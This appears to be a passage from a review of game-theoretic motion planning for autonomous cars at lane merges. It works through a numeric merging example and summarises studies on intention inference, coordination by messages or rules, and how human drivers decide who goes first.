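Laine and colleagues consider multiple hypotheses about another driver's intentions, such as whether a slow car will change lanes. They add a copy of the other car to the game for each hypothesis and make only the copy responsible for avoiding a collision. They then add each copy's cost, multiplied by the odds $p/(1-p)$ of that hypothesis, to the ego car's cost. The ego car's plan accounts for the copies' reactions, so it leaves more room for a likely copy than for an unlikely one.

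If A goes first and gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that B will merge, its best position is

$$x_A = 10 + 2p$$

With $p$ close to 1, A goes to almost 12 m and leaves B's target free. With $p = 0.1$, A goes to 10.2 m and relies on B to stop at 6.2 m. If B then merges and drives to 8 m, the gap is only 2.2 m. The method adjusts A's plan only slightly for a 10% risk, which isn't enough when the outcome may be a crash. Most of Laine and colleagues' examples took 2 to 3 seconds to solve, and one took 31 seconds. They did not test the method with replanning.

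A car can also choose its actions to learn the other driver's objective. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing a leader's inputs so that the follower's predicted responses differ as much as possible between hypotheses about its objective. In simulation, this identified the follower's objective faster than random inputs did.

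In the merging example, suppose A leads and wants to know whether B's target is 6 m or 8 m. If A stops at 10 m, B ends at 6 m in both cases and A learns nothing. If A goes on to 12 m, B ends at its actual target. A driver with no room to choose reveals little about its preferences, so A has to give up some progress to find out.

### Messages, rules and emergency braking

Cars that can exchange messages don't need to guess which equilibrium the other will play. If A and B know each other's costs and use equal multipliers, they only have to agree on who goes first, which takes one bit. Otherwise they also have to agree on a number, such as where B will stop. Lin and Tian describe merging with communication between vehicles as a coalition game, in which the cars pursue a shared objective.

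A third party can also coordinate the vehicles. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* suggests studying correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player what to do. At the narrow junction, a mediator could flip a coin to decide whether the lorry or the car goes. The average total delay would be 3.5 seconds, compared with 54 if each vehicle flipped its own coin. Neither would gain by disobeying, since a vehicle told to yield knows the other is going.

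Right-of-way rules achieve the same result without messages, provided they also make the car without priority responsible for keeping the distance. But the car with priority then relies entirely on the other. If A has priority but B doesn't know the rule and drives to its target, the gap is 2 m. The same problem occurred in Huang and colleagues' simulated races, where opponents whose planners ignored the rules blocked attackers illegally.

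A car could instead protect itself against every equilibrium, but this leads to the overcautious driving that game-theoretic planning is supposed to prevent. B might end from 6 to 8 m or from 10 to 12 m, so the lowest-cost position that is safe for A in all cases is 16 m. By the same reasoning, B would stop at 2 m. The cars would end 14 m apart at a total cost of 36, compared with 1 at the best equilibrium.

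A safety controller is less wasteful if it intervenes only when the car is about to lose its last chance to stop. At 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² takes about 8 m, plus 1 m for a planning step. Recognising B's equilibrium takes 1.5 seconds, or another 15 m, so A must start watching B about 24 m before the lanes meet to leave room to stop. The controller prevents the crash but doesn't decide which car goes first, so two cars that both brake can end up in gridlock, as Kim and colleagues' naive planners did.

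### How people settle who goes first

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* cites work by Kita showing that a game-theoretic model explains human merging better than the assumption that drivers accept any gap above a fixed size. But people may play the game without reaching an equilibrium. Lin and Tian mention level-$k$ reasoning as a model of such behavior. In a simple version, a level-0 driver ignores the other car, a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on.

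At level 0 in the merging example, A drives to 10 m and B to 8 m. At level 1, A moves up to 12 m and B drops back to 6 m. At level 2, both return to their targets. Two drivers at the same level therefore end up either 2 m or 6 m apart. If their levels differ by one, they keep exactly 4 m and are in equilibrium. So a planner that reasons further than the other driver does not necessarily coordinate better.

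Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, observed nine pairs of human drivers. Each pair merged 110 times, with both drivers controlling only their acceleration. Neither driver had the right of way, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. The drivers could not see or hear each other, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a collision.

The starting positions and speeds largely determined which car went first. In five of the ten unequal starting conditions, the same car went first in every trial that did not end in a collision. According to the statistical model that Siebinga and colleagues fitted, a car that would reach the merge point 2 m ahead of the other, at the same speed, goes first about 90% of the time. A planner that always expected the car ahead to go first would be wrong in roughly one such encounter in ten.

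There were 28 collisions in 990 trials. Five were in the 90 trials in which the cars started level, too few to show that level starts were more dangerous. Those trials did take the longest to resolve, as the tie in the merging example would suggest. These collision rates don't carry over to real roads, since every trial began on a collision course and nobody could get hurt.

The participants chose an acceleration, held it for a while, and changed it only at a few key moments, which Siebinga and colleagues take as evidence against models in which drivers constantly optimize. This is a problem for a planner that infers intentions ten times a second. A driver who hasn't reacted yet looks like one who insists on going first. The 15 observations that made A 95% sure of B's intention may all reflect a single decision by B, in which case A is far too confident.

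The 2026 review lists how to choose among several equilibria as an unsolved problem and calls for tests of whether game-theoretic planners choose as people do, including in unfamiliar conditions. Siebinga and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could start a planner from the same 11 conditions and compare how often each car goes first.
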